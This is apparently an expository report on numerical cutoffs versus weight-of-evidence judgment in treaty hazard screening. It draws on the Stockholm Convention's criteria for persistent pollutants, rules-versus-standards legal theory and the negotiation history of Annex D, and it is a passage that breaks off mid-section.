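# Numerical Cutoffs and Weight-of-Evidence Judgment in Treaty Hazard Screening

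## What a hazard screening test does

Treaties that control hazards usually apply their duties to a list of items. The body of the treaty sets out the duties, such as to stop making a substance or not to export a weapon without a licence, and an annex or schedule names the items they cover. Adding an item to that annex is called listing. A hazard screening test is a set of criteria, applied near the start of the listing process, that a candidate must meet before governments list it or, more often, before experts review it more fully.

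Some tests set a numerical cutoff. A chemical may qualify because half of it takes more than six months to break down in soil, or a missile because it can fly 300 km. Other tests rely on experts to weigh everything known about the candidate, and many combine the two approaches. People have long debated which approach works better for chemicals, and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI laws use the amount of computing that went into training a system because no one has a stable measure of what the system can do.

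### How a chemical gets onto a treaty list

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty adopted in 2001, controls persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which are chemicals that last for years, travel far from where people release them, build up in living things and do harm. It began with a list of 12. One reason to keep a list is that the treaty's parties can add to it without renegotiating the treaty. They had added 16 chemicals by the start of 2018, according to *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals currently under regulatory scrutiny?* (McLachlan, 2018). The other reason is that people can look chemicals up. *Criteria 5*, a page of guidance for pesticide regulators from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), points out that officials can easily find the listed pesticides on the treaty's website but must assess for themselves whether an unlisted one meets the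 criteria.

The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate* sets out five steps for listing a chemical, and other chemical regimes follow something similar. Any party may nominate a chemical. The secretariat checks that the file is complete and passes it to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, a group of 31 experts nominated by parties from the five UN regions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The committee then applies the screening criteria. If the chemical passes, the committee collects more information and writes a risk profile to determine whether the chemical, once it has travelled, is likely to do enough harm to warrant global action, which the screening criteria do not settle. A risk management evaluation then adds social and economic considerations, and the committee makes a recommendation. Finally, the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member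 governments, decides whether to list the chemical and under what controls.

The numerical screening cutoffs apply at the second of five steps, so a chemical can meet them and still never be listed. The treaty also requires governments to decide whether to list a chemical "in a precautionary manner", taking account of scientific uncertainty. According to an EU document on EU Monitor, the treaty puts the precautionary principle into operation in its article on listing.

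The end product is a short decision. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) reproduces one that lists the industrial chemical PFHxS, its salts and related compounds. Decisions do not always bind every party quickly. The Government of Canada's *Amendements aux annexes A et C de la Convention de Stockholm* (2022) collects listing decisions that the parties adopted between 2011 and 2019. All of them took effect for Canada on 1 August 2022, about eleven years after the earliest was adopted.

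### The properties behind the numbers

Persistence is a chemical's resistance to breaking down in the environment. It is usually measured by half-life, the time it takes for half of the chemical to disappear from a given medium, such as water, soil or sediment. If 100 grams soak into a garden bed where the half-life is six months, 50 grams remain after six months, 25 after a year and about 6 after two years. With a half-life of five years, 87 grams would remain after one year and 25 after ten. The same chemical can have a short half-life in water and a long one in sediment, so a half-life needs to be reported with its medium.

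In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) use a deliberately simple model, with one box each for air, surface ocean and soil, to show how persistence affects a chemical's buildup over time. They simulated releasing hypothetical chemicals into the air at the same constant rate. Levels of those with a half-life of 2 days stabilised after 20 days, while levels of those with a half-life of 2,000 days took between 33 and 48.5 years to do so. In a second run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell for ten, and the level of the long-lived chemical kept rising for more than four years after emissions peaked. A ban on such a chemical stops new emissions but does not remove what has already been released.

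Bioaccumulation is the build-up of a chemical in living things. For animals in water, the standard measure is the bioconcentration factor (BCF), the concentration in the organism divided by the concentration in the water around it. If a lake holds 1 microgram of a chemical per litre and its fish hold 5,000 micrograms per kilogram, the BCF is 5,000. A 200-gram fillet from that lake contains as much of the chemical as 1,000 litres of the water, which is 500 days' drinking at two litres a day. Biomagnification is the rise in concentration from prey to predator along a food chain.

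Measuring a BCF requires a test on live animals, and many chemicals have no measured value. For those, regulators use log Kow, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a chemical's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water. Octanol is an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. A log Kow of 5 means the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times that in water, and a log Kow of 6 means it is a million times.

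Toxicity, the capacity to harm people or wildlife, is harder to put into one figure because it depends on the dose, the species and the kind of harm. The Stockholm criteria set no number for it. For long-range transport, their only number is a two-day half-life in air, for chemicals that travel that way. FAO calls these two criteria "to some extent subjective", and its software for identifying highly hazardous pesticides covers only persistence and bioaccumulation. Regulators have to judge toxicity and long-range transport themselves. Other screening tools may well also include only the criteria with numbers, leaving the rest to be assessed if someone has time.

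### One invented chemical under two tests

A cutoff is a fixed number that decides, or helps to decide, whether a candidate meets a criterion. In a weight-of-evidence judgment, experts assess all the relevant information together. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Food Safety Authority, divides this work into three steps. Assessors sort the evidence into lines of similar type (such as laboratory tests or measurements in wildlife), weigh each line, and then combine the lines to reach an answer. When weighing the evidence, they consider whether the information is correct (reliability), how much it would contribute to the answer if it were correct (relevance), and whether the different lines are compatible (consistency).

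Take an invented substance, Chemical Q, and a test with two cutoffs: a half-life in soil above six months and a BCF above 5,000.

| Evidence on Chemical Q | Under the cutoffs | Under weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in soil of 150 days, in a laboratory at 20 °C | Fails | Reliable, but breakdown is slower in cold soil, so the figure probably understates persistence in the Arctic |
| BCF of 3,900 in carp | Fails | Reliable; points to substantial build-up |
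| Levels in seals on a remote coast doubled in 12 years | Not considered | Highly relevant to both properties, though rising production could explain part of the increase |
| Q still present in lake mud laid down 30 years ago | Not considered | Supports persistence; only one lake |
| A field trial that found no Q in soil after a year | Not considered | Counts against persistence, but the instruments could not detect low levels |

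Any official applying the two cutoffs to this file would reject Q within an afternoon, but a committee weighing the evidence could reasonably pass it. The seal data matter most here because they show the chemical reaching and accumulating in the sort of place the treaty exists to protect, and neither cutoff takes them into account.

Another committee could reasonably reject Q, however, if it trusted the field trial more or attributed the seal findings to higher production. The decision also depends heavily on how sure the experts have to be. The OECD's *Guiding Principles and Key Elements for Establishing a Weight of Evidence* (2019) contrasts the confidence of about 95% that scientists typically demand before they reject a hypothesis with the lower standard, anything above 50%, that may suffice in risk assessment. Q might meet the lower standard but not the higher one on the same data. The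 OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that harmonises chemical testing among its members, acknowledges that weighing evidence relies on human judgment and is open to bias. It therefore recommends that assessors state the question and the acceptable uncertainty first, record how they found and weighed the evidence, and publish enough for others to reproduce or dispute the result. Practice has often fallen short of this. Citing a 2005 review, the OECD reports that the most common approaches among regulatory agencies were "metaphorical", meaning that the agencies spoke of weighing evidence without describing any systematic method.

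An alternative-evidence clause combines the two kinds of test by letting a candidate meet a criterion through other evidence when it misses the cutoff or when nobody can measure the relevant quantity. The Stockholm Convention's *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, for instance, sets half-lives for persistence but also allows evidence that a chemical is "otherwise sufficiently persistent". Under such a clause, Q's sponsors could accept the 150-day figure and rely on the evidence from the seals and the lake mud.

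Applying a numerical cutoff involves judgment, because someone has to produce the value compared with it, and for most chemicals that value comes from a computer estimate. *Assessment of chemical screening outcomes based on different partitioning property estimation methods* screened 529 chemicals against criteria for transport and bioaccumulation four times, each time with a different method of predicting how the chemicals divide between media. The four methods gave consistent results for only 70% of the chemicals. The outcome for the other 160 or so depended on the method used.

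### Two kinds of error

A screening test can produce false positives, which are candidates that meet the criteria but do not pose the hazard the treaty addresses, and false negatives, which pose the hazard but do not meet the criteria. McLachlan, an environmental chemist at Stockholm University, argues that the Stockholm criteria are prone to both errors when people apply them to chemicals unlike those the drafters had in mind.

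McLachlan's false negatives are the perfluorinated acids, a family that includes PFOS and PFOA. They hardly degrade in water, they travel long distances, and some are toxic, but their BCF in fish does not reach 5,000. The review committee decided that PFOS met the bioaccumulation criterion anyway, based on other evidence, chiefly that it biomagnifies in air-breathing predators. In this case the cutoff failed, and a less rigid reading of the criterion made up for it. McLachlan worries about chemicals that even this reading would miss, such as one that people take in mainly through drinking water and that never builds up in animals.

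The false positive is D4, an ingredient of silicones and cosmetics. It persists in sediment, has a BCF of 12,400 in fish, turns up in Arctic air and harms aquatic life at low concentrations, so on a first reading it meets every criterion. But D4 breaks down in air and quickly in water, and very little reaches the remote sediment in which it would last. In a simulation that McLachlan cites, 30 years of equal emissions left about 200,000 kg of a classic POP in the Arctic and about half a kilogram of D4. Each criterion was true of D4 somewhere, only not in the same place. (McLachlan discloses past research funding from the silicone industry, among other sources. The simulation is other researchers' work, and whether it settles D4's status remains open to dispute.)

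Wrongly rejecting a POP at the screening stage is harder to correct than wrongly passing a harmless chemical. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are real POPs. A strict screen passes 14 of them along with 10 harmless chemicals, and a loose one passes 19 along with 80 harmless chemicals. The loose screen leaves the committee with 99 risk profiles to write instead of 24, which is a heavy burden, but the committee can still clear the 80 harmless chemicals at that stage. The six POPs that the strict screen rejected are not reviewed again unless somebody renominates them. If that takes ten years, another ten years of emissions will have entered soil and water, where they break down slowly.

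McLachlan accepts this reasoning, calling a false positive "principally less problematic" because the risk profile can correct it. He adds that it still takes up time the parties could spend on worse chemicals, and that it casts suspicion on the substance, which can cost its makers money. The OECD similarly accepts more uncertainty when assessors pick chemicals for further evaluation, but says they should aim for a low rate of both false positives and false negatives when they set chemicals aside, perhaps for good. The tolerance for false positives depends entirely on the later review, which is absent where crossing a numerical cutoff triggers the legal duties directly.

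### Five questions for every case

Listing tests for pesticides, rockets and AI models look very different on paper. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. What does the number measure? It may capture the hazard itself or a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Log Kow is a proxy for the BCF, which is in turn a proxy for how much of a chemical animals and people end up carrying. Cousins and colleagues go further and propose that high persistence alone should justify regulation, as a proxy for harms no one has discovered yet. Training compute stands in a similar relation to what an AI system can do.

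2. Where did it come from? Rodan, Pennington and colleagues (1999), writing while the Stockholm negotiations were under way, describe criteria whose drafters took the original 12 substances as their guide. A number fitted to known cases may be excellent for more of the same and poor for anything new.

3. What happens to candidates near the number, or outside what it can measure? Chemical Q at 150 days is a near miss, while a chemical that accumulates by some route other than fish and water lies outside the measurement altogether. Some tests have an alternative-evidence clause for such candidates and some have nothing.

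4. Who decides? Scientists, diplomats, licensing officials, judges and the manufacturer itself all appear in one regime or another. Under the Stockholm Convention the experts recommend and the governments decide, so a candidate can win the scientific argument and still lose the vote.

5. How do people revise it? Revising the list and revising the number are separate matters, and the first can run far ahead of the second. The Stockholm list had more than doubled by 2018, on the basis of criteria that go back to an expert group which finished its work in 1999.

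## What legal theory predicts about rules and standards

In legal theory, a rule's content is set before anyone applies it, as with a speed limit of 90 km/h, while a standard's content is set when someone applies it, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A cutoff is a rule, and a weight-of-evidence judgment is a standard. An alternative-evidence clause attaches a standard to a rule, so the legal arguments about both apply to it.

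### The cost of deciding early

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) bases its economic analysis on the cost of working out what the law requires, whether that happens when the law is written or when it is applied. Rules usually cost more to create because their drafters must study the problem and settle the answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to use because the people they bind, and later the officials who judge their conduct, must each work out the answer themselves.

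A simplified formula captures the comparison. Let F be the cost of writing the test, a the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times people apply it:

Cost of a rule = F(rule) + n × a(rule)

Cost of a standard = F(standard) + n × a(standard)

The two are equal at n* = [F(rule) − F(standard)] ÷ [a(standard) − a(rule)]. Above n* the rule is cheaper.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cutoff costs €3 million to research and negotiate and €1,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs €300,000 to write and €46,000 per case to apply. Then n* is €2.7 million divided by €45,000, or 60 cases.

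| | Treaty committee, 3 cases a year | Licensing office, 5,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in ten years | 30 | 50,000 |
| Ten-year cost of the rule | €3.03 million | €53 million |
| Ten-year cost of the standard | €1.68 million | €2.3 billion |
| Time until the rule pays for itself | 20 years | Less than a week |

The cases also have to be similar. If the committee's candidates came in five kinds, and each kind needed its own €3 million cutoff, the rule would pay for itself only after about 327 cases, or more than a century at three cases a year.

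On these figures a treaty committee should prefer a standard, but its own caseload may be the wrong value for n. Kaplow's second argument is that people who can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans are more likely to act as the law intends than they would be under a standard that officials interpret only after people have acted. A chemical company choosing among 400 candidate molecules can check each against a half-life cutoff, but it can only guess how a committee would judge them. Counting those 400 checks as applications of the test would raise n well above 60, so even a committee that decides three cases a year may have good reason to publish a numerical cutoff.

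A committee's early decisions under a standard can serve as precedents, which make later cases easier to decide and gradually turn the standard into something like a rule. This favours starting with a standard. But the formula treats costs as known, while in practice a manufacturer often knows far more than the regulator about its product and what a restriction would cost. A standard gives the manufacturer more to argue over and an incentive to argue selectively, which favours a rule.

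### Precision, fit and the people who read the test

The formula so far leaves out how often each test gives the wrong answer. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) accounts for these errors by dividing a rule's precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone concerned understands its words the same way, accessible if it is easy to apply to a real situation, and congruent if it produces the results its makers wanted.

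His worked example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policy aim is that pilots should stop flying when the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of training a replacement. Diver drafts it three ways:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. Anyone can apply this, but it grounds many safe pilots and may keep some dangerous ones in the air.
- Nobody may fly if they pose an "unreasonable risk of an accident". This appears to match the aim closely, but people will interpret it in widely different ways.
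- Nobody may fly if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. This is objective and might separate good risks from bad ones, at the price of being laborious to use.

Diver doubts that a compromise avoids the problem. An exception for healthy pilots over 60 requires a definition of "healthy", which will again be vague, arbitrary or long. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable adds little transparency unless the list also gives their weights. The same point applies to weight-of-evidence guidance, much of which consists of such lists.

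He concedes that transparency depends on the audience. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", the first two versions would be equally transparent. Similarly, a committee of toxicologists who have worked together for ten years may well share an understanding of "sufficiently persistent" that an outsider could not get from the text.

Diver proposes that rule-makers estimate the social costs and benefits of each draft and choose the one with the largest net benefit, but nobody has most of those estimates at the drafting stage. Courts and legislators have tended to criticise whichever fault they encounter. Diver cites a state judge who barred a liquor board from refusing licences until it wrote down its criteria, and a federal court that told the broadcasting regulator to consider exceptions to its written rules. The Administrative Conference of the United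 States (ACUS), for which Diver did part of this research, generally favoured precision. It urged the securities regulator to put its policies into rules "to the maximum feasible extent" and made similar recommendations on immigration, parole and banking. That is defensible as a default, because an agency that must commit itself in writing cannot easily treat similar applicants differently, even if its rule fits imperfectly.

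In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concentrated on how well rules fit their purposes. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Rules can fit poorly because drafters cannot foresee everything, circumstances change, and people can evade a rule by doing something just outside it that causes the same harm. The bioaccumulation cutoff was under-inclusive for PFOS, and according to McLachlan, the Stockholm criteria as a whole are over-inclusive for D4.

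Kaplow answers this well by separating when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. Bad fit comes largely from simplicity, and a rule need not be simple. Diver's tables are a rule, and they fit better than a cutoff at the sixtieth birthday. A tired official can also apply a subtle standard crudely. A fair comparison therefore compares a cutoff with what a real committee would do with the time and data it has.

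The formula can also include errors by adding the average harm from wrong decisions to each application cost. In the example above, the rule saves €45,000 per case. If the cutoff's mistakes cost €50,000 more per case than the committee's would, the standard is cheaper at any volume. Large caseloads therefore favour rules only where the cutoff number measures the hazard reasonably well.

### Certainty in a changing field

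In *Making tax law more certain*, John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, accepts that rules give certainty in simple, stable fields but disputes that they do so in complex, fast-changing ones, for which he develops a different approach. Most critics of rules, by contrast, grant that rules are predictable. In tax, his example, people design transactions just outside a precise rule, the legislature adds another rule, and the next transaction exploits the gap between the two. After some years, taxpayers face a thick code and have little idea how its parts will apply to anything new.

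Braithwaite's remedy is to make general principles, including one against avoidance, legally binding and to write rules for the complicated areas. A principle overrides any rule that conflicts with it. The rules help people apply the principles, whereas judges usually consult a principle to interpret an unclear rule.

In a chemical treaty this might mean a binding duty to control substances that last long enough to accumulate far from their source, with a half-life of six months as guidance. A manufacturer who adjusted a molecule to bring its half-life down to 170 days would gain little. Braithwaite also had evidence from nursing homes, where he and Valerie Braithwaite found that Australian inspectors using a few dozen broad standards rated homes more consistently than American inspectors using hundreds of specific ones. The American inspectors had so many items to check that they had to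 choose which to pursue, and their choices differed.

However, a principle gives certainty only if people can predict who will invoke it and how. A national tax system has one revenue authority and a hierarchy of courts to settle what a principle means. Many treaties have nothing comparable, and a government that suspects its rivals of acting in bad faith may prefer a number it can check, because those rivals would also get to interpret a principle. The nursing home finding concerns the effect of having hundreds of rules at once, so it does not show that one clear number would have done worse than a broad standard. Most listing tests have only a handful of rules.

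### One laboratory test near the line

A clear cutoff can still give unpredictable results because someone has to measure the quantity. Suppose a chemical's true half-life in soil is 150 days and the cutoff is 180. If laboratory results scatter lognormally around the true value (their logarithms follow a bell curve), with a standard deviation of a factor of two, about two-thirds of tests will give a figure between 75 and 300 days.

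The true value is ln(180/150) ÷ ln 2 = 0.182 ÷ 0.693 = 0.26 standard deviations from the cutoff. About 40% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so a single test has a 40% chance of wrongly putting this chemical over the cutoff. If two laboratories each run one test, their results will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff 48% of the time. Averaging the logarithms of four independent results reduces the chance of error to about 30%, and reducing it to 5% would take around 40 tests.

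Measurement error causes problems only for candidate chemicals near the cutoff. A chemical with a true half-life of 20 days would exceed the cutoff in fewer than one test in a thousand. How much measurement error matters therefore depends on how many candidates are close to the cutoff, and drafters seldom know this when they choose it.

It also depends on who runs the tests. If a chemical's true half-life is 360 days, twice the cutoff, a single test would wrongly clear it 16% of the time. A company that ran five tests and submitted only the lowest result would get it cleared 58% of the time. The company can do this in the laboratory, before the regulator sees a figure, even though the usual argument for rules is that they leave less room for manoeuvre. A committee that asked for all five results would probably notice the selection.

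### Criteria that must all be met

Most chemical tests combine several criteria. In a second constructed example, a candidate must meet three criteria, each of which catches 80% of true hazards. If their errors are independent, the whole test catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of true hazards and misses nearly half. For the whole test to catch 80%, each criterion would have to catch about 93%.

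Independence is a strong assumption. If all three criteria missed the same hazards, the test would catch 80%, and if no two missed the same one, it would catch only 40%. Real criteria probably fall somewhere between. Requiring all three does screen out more harmless candidates. If each criterion independently admits 30% of them, all three together admit under 3%.

A drafter can also change how the criteria combine without changing the criteria themselves. Requiring any two of the three would catch more of the hazards (about 90%) but also admit more of the harmless candidates (about 22%). This choice can matter as much as whether a criterion is a number or a judgment, though people debating that question can easily overlook it.

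### How consistently people apply a standard

A common complaint about standards is that different people applying them reach different answers. International health law can be used to check this. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) explains that the Regulations require all 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to detect, assess and report any event that might become an international emergency. Each country's designated office, called its national focal point, uses a form in Annex 2 to help decide what to report. The form asks whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread internationally, and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. An event is reportable if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. None of the four has a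 numerical cutoff.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, treated the form as a screening test. One investigator applied it to 175 past outbreaks and other disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The form would have caught 44 of these, or 96%. It would also have flagged 80 of the 129 other events, so only a little over a third of its alerts would have been justified.

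The rate of agreement between the investigator and the panel varied enormously by criterion.

| Criterion | Agreement between investigator and panel |
|---|---|
| Serious public health effect | 50% |
| Unusual or unexpected | 58% |
| International spread | 81% |
| Travel or trade restrictions | 96% |

Much of the difference is presumably because records show whether a government closed a border, while "serious" has no clear cutoff. Edelstein and colleagues recommend tightening the first two criteria if WHO wants fewer false alarms. Their table is only partial evidence about consistency, because the investigator was forecasting and the panel was looking back, so some of the disagreement reflects the difficulty of prediction.

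The three experts' agreement with each other is a cleaner measure. Their intraclass correlation was 0.68, where 1 would mean that scores differed only because the events did. Individually, they matched the panel's consensus on 77%, 85% and 86% of events, though each expert's own view had helped to form that consensus. This is moderately good agreement for people who were not allowed to confer.

There is less evidence on the officials themselves. Haustein and colleagues compared the notification decisions of national focal points in 2011. Edelstein and colleagues report that this study found high reliability, and that the officials correctly identified 80% of the events that warranted a report and 50% of those that did not. The first percentage is based on five events and the second on four. A WHO workshop in 2006 got 100% and 55% from ten events, using unpublished methods. All three exercises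 suggest that the test misses few reportable events but raises many false alarms.

Edelstein and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to broad criteria, but requiring only two of the four criteria must also contribute. Suppose four independent criteria each flag 80% of true emergencies and 30% of other events. Requiring at least two would flag 97% of true emergencies and 35% of other events. To reach the study's 62% false-alarm rate, each criterion would have to flag about 46% of other events, so the criteria are probably worded too broadly as well.

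Fifty-four of the 175 events involved resistance to antimicrobial drugs, which the form's designers had not planned for. Edelstein and colleagues found no strong evidence that the form performed differently on these events. A numerical cutoff based on a measure such as deaths in the first month would probably have missed most of them.

People agree fairly well on concrete questions and poorly on vague ones, so this evidence does not support the simple claim that they apply standards inconsistently. The experts here agreed more than two laboratories would when testing a chemical near the cutoff, although that comparison favors the experts because not all of the 175 events were close calls. Regulators can still diverge under a standard, as they did over the siloxanes, the family that includes D4. Courts that require regulators to explain their decisions may be part of the answer.

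### What the theories predict

The theories make different predictions about real listing tests, and some of them could turn out to be wrong.

- Bodies that decide a few dissimilar cases a year should rely on judgment, and offices that process thousands of similar ones should rely on cutoffs. A small committee that applied its numbers strictly for decades, with good results, would count against Kaplow.
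- A cutoff drawn from known hazards should fit new kinds badly. If Sunstein is right, officials will then stretch the wording or use an exception. Tests with no exception should produce more decisions that the officials themselves regard as mistakes.
- Where a manufacturer controls the measured quantity, products should cluster just below the cutoff. This should be stronger for engineered performance, which a designer can adjust, than for the half-life of an existing chemical.
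- In fast-moving fields, precise rules should need constant revision and become harder to predict as they accumulate. Braithwaite's claim would be in trouble if exporters or developers in such a field still preferred the numbers after several rounds of amendment.
- Disputes under a standard should concentrate on the vaguest criterion and on borderline candidates. Disputes under a cutoff should concentrate on measurement: which test, in which medium, and whose data.
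- Tests that require every criterion should miss real hazards unless something softens them, such as an alternative-evidence clause or a committee willing to read the criteria loosely.

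## How the Stockholm Convention's screening numbers were negotiated

Annex D of the Stockholm Convention sets out four screening criteria, and a chemical must meet all of them. Each criterion can be met in at least two ways. If there were only one way to meet each, the test would miss many real hazards. Governments negotiated the text between 1998 and 2000. Scientific evidence narrowed the range for most of the numbers, and governments then chose values within it, in one case apparently by trading one number for another.

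### The text of Annex D

| Criterion | Route with a number | Routes without a number |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil, or above six months in sediment | Or evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify considering it |
| Bioaccumulation | BCF or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, in the absence of such data, log Kow above 5 | Or other reasons for concern, such as high bioaccumulation in other species or high toxicity; or monitoring data from living things |
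| Long-range transport | Properties or model results that show the potential for transport, with a half-life in air above two days if the chemical travels significantly by air | Or measured levels of potential concern far from the source; or monitoring data showing that transport may have occurred by air, water or migratory species |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment; or toxicity data that indicate the potential for it |

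(The bioaccumulation factor resembles the BCF but also counts what an animal takes in with its food.)

Under the Stockholm Convention, a chemical must meet all four screening criteria, but it can meet each one by any of the routes listed for it. The exception is log Kow, which counts only when there is no measured bioconcentration factor (BCF) or bioaccumulation factor. The insecticide alpha-cypermethrin has a log Kow of 5.5, above the cutoff, but its measured BCF in fish is 910, and a United Nations assessment concluded that it fails the numerical route for bioaccumulation.

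The two-day half-life in air applies only to the route based on properties and models, so a government that can show worrying levels of a chemical in Arctic wildlife may use another route and ignore the cutoff. The wording is also softer than in the persistence clause. A half-life in air "should be" above two days, whereas the persistence clause calls for evidence that a half-life "is" above its cutoff.

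Toxicity appears twice, as a criterion of its own and as a way to meet the bioaccumulation criterion. A hypothetical chemical that lasts for years in water, travels far, is extremely toxic to fish and has a BCF of 50 would miss the bioaccumulation cutoff by a factor of 100. On a literal reading, its toxicity could still satisfy that criterion, and the same data could also satisfy the criterion on adverse effects.

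### Article 8(3) and the result of a pass or a fail

Article 8(3) requires the review committee to apply these criteria in a flexible and transparent way, and to consider all the information before it in an integrative and balanced manner. The treaty does not define "flexible", but the word at least makes it hard to argue that a chemical must fail screening because its half-life in soil is only 170 days.

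A chemical that passes screening goes on to a risk profile. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report on the last round of talks, *5th Session of the INC for an International Legally Binding Instrument* (2000), explains that if a chemical fails, the government that proposed it can submit it again. If the committee rejects it a second time, that government can appeal to the Conference of the Parties, which may send the chemical forward itself.

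The European Union (EU) had pushed for a larger role for the Conference, and one country objected that it had expected governments to step in only at the final decision on listing. Delegates also disagreed about whether the Conference should have to use the committee's criteria. Under the agreed text, the Conference bases its decision on the screening criteria, taking into account the committee's evaluation and any new information. A government can appeal only a rejection, so one that thinks the committee was wrong to pass a chemical has to make its case at the later stages.

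### What the experts started from

Negotiations on the treaty opened in June 1998, and governments asked a Criteria Expert Group to draft the criteria. The group met twice, in Bangkok in October 1998 and in Vienna in June 1999. Over 100 delegates attended the Bangkok meeting, where the hosts had expected 40 to 60.

Delegates had two models. One was the 12 substances already chosen for the treaty. The other was a regional protocol on POPs that members of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) had signed that June, together with decision 1998/2 on how to add substances to it. Germany named both as starting points, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Session of the Criteria Expert Group (CEG-1) for Persistent Organic Pollutants* (1998). France proposed starting from the criteria in the UNECE decision, and Canada agreed that they were useful.

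The influence of the UNECE decision is clearest in the criterion on long-range transport. The decision required either a half-life in air above two days and a vapour pressure below 1,000 pascals, or monitoring data from remote regions. Delegates kept the two-day threshold but dropped the vapour pressure limit. France did not want to exclude more volatile chemicals, and Finland pointed out that the UNECE criteria covered only transport by air, while the new treaty also had to cover other routes.

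The negotiators had other precedents available. Canada had proposed very similar values for persistence and bioaccumulation in 1995, and a Canadian, Andrew Gilman, co-chaired the working group on criteria at both sessions. The United States circulated a summary of the values used in several existing programmes.

Many delegations accepted numbers on the understanding that they were indicative. Cameroon gave the reason most plainly, noting that the UNECE values came from a regional agreement. Iceland, South Africa and the United States also wanted to treat the values as indicative, and the chemical industry's international association asked whether the bioaccumulation figures would be guidelines or set levels. In response, the experts added a sentence directly after the criteria, calling for a "transparent, flexible and integrative" application of "the numerical criteria". The UN Environment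 Programme (UNEP), which ran the talks, reproduced the sentence in its *Report of the First Session of the Criteria Expert Group* (1998). The flexibility therefore originally applied to the numbers in particular.

In Vienna, Japan proposed deleting the phrase. It had brought a flow chart for screening chemicals to Bangkok, so it may well have wanted a more mechanical test. The working group on procedure had to discuss what the phrase meant, and the experts kept it.

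### The numbers that were settled early

Negotiators put square brackets around text they have not agreed on. By the end of the Bangkok session, the BCF of 5,000 and the half-lives of six months in soil and sediment and two days in air had no brackets.

The two-day half-life cutoff for air had a scientific argument behind it. *Consideration of possible criteria for identifying further persistent organic pollutants* (1998), which the UNEP secretariat prepared before the talks, cited modelling in which substantial quantities of a chemical with that half-life were still in the air after eight to ten days, long enough to travel several thousand kilometres. A two-day half-life leaves about 6% of the chemical after eight days and 3% after ten. Whether that is substantial depends on how much people release, but the cutoff is at least based on how far a chemical can travel. It also fitted the 12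 original substances, which all had half-lives in air of two days or more.

The case for a BCF cutoff of 5,000 was weaker. UNEP found that regulators were using BCF values between 1,000 and 5,000 to identify POPs, and the experts chose the top of that range. This made the numerical criterion as strict as any then in use. Some delegates had suggested accepting a lower bioaccumulation figure for more toxic chemicals, and the Bangkok text did something similar by letting a chemical with a BCF "significantly lower than 5,000" qualify if there were other reasons for concern, such as high toxicity.

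Nobody produced a number for toxicity, and UNEP reported that no internationally agreed figure existed. Attempts to set a number for distance also failed. Sweden suggested defining long-range transport as exposure more than 100 kilometres from the source, and Russia replied that the size of a region varies with the country and its climate. Annex D uses the word "distant" without giving a figure.

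### Two months or six in water

The longest argument over a number was about the half-life in water. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Session of the Criteria Expert Group (CEG-2) for Persistent Organic Pollutants* (1999) records that Denmark, Germany for the EU, Senegal and Greenpeace favoured two months. Senegal argued that people face greater exposure through water than through soil, and Greenpeace argued that chemicals move more easily in water. The United States and Japan wanted six months, which Japan defended as consistent with the figures for soil and sediment.

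After a year, 1.6% of a chemical with a two-month half-life is left, compared with 25% of one with a six-month half-life. UNEP had said that there was "no clear demarcation line" between persistent and non-persistent chemicals, and governments and organisations answering its survey had suggested both two months and six. The original 12 chemicals did not help to decide between the two, because all had long half-lives in water and soil, several years for some of them.

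The United States added that existing test methods were poor at distinguishing persistence of two months from persistence of six. If so, a laboratory often cannot show that a chemical falls between the two proposed cutoffs, and the choice of cutoff mostly decides how to treat chemicals whose persistence is uncertain. Although the United States voted for six months, at home it was proposing to use two months, with a bioaccumulation factor of 1,000, as the point at which to require more test data on new chemicals. One can defend a lower number for requiring tests than for nominating a chemical for global control, though a chemical that meets the Stockholm screening criteria also only moves on to further review.

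There was little data to apply either number to. Germany had surveyed about 2,000 chemicals and found very little information on half-lives in water or air. Ethiopia and Indonesia questioned whether results from temperate countries held in the tropics. The experts agreed that a half-life should measure breakdown, so a chemical that only moves from water into mud does not count as degraded. They left test methods to bodies such as the OECD, and Annex D specifies neither a method nor a temperature. A chemical's measured half-life can therefore fall on either side of the cutoff depending on the temperature of the test.

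### Log Kow and Colombia's question

Denmark and Cuba wanted a log Kow cutoff of 4, and Japan and Indonesia wanted 5, though Japan had suggested 4 in Bangkok. The lower cutoff would admit chemicals with octanol-water partition coefficients a tenth as high.

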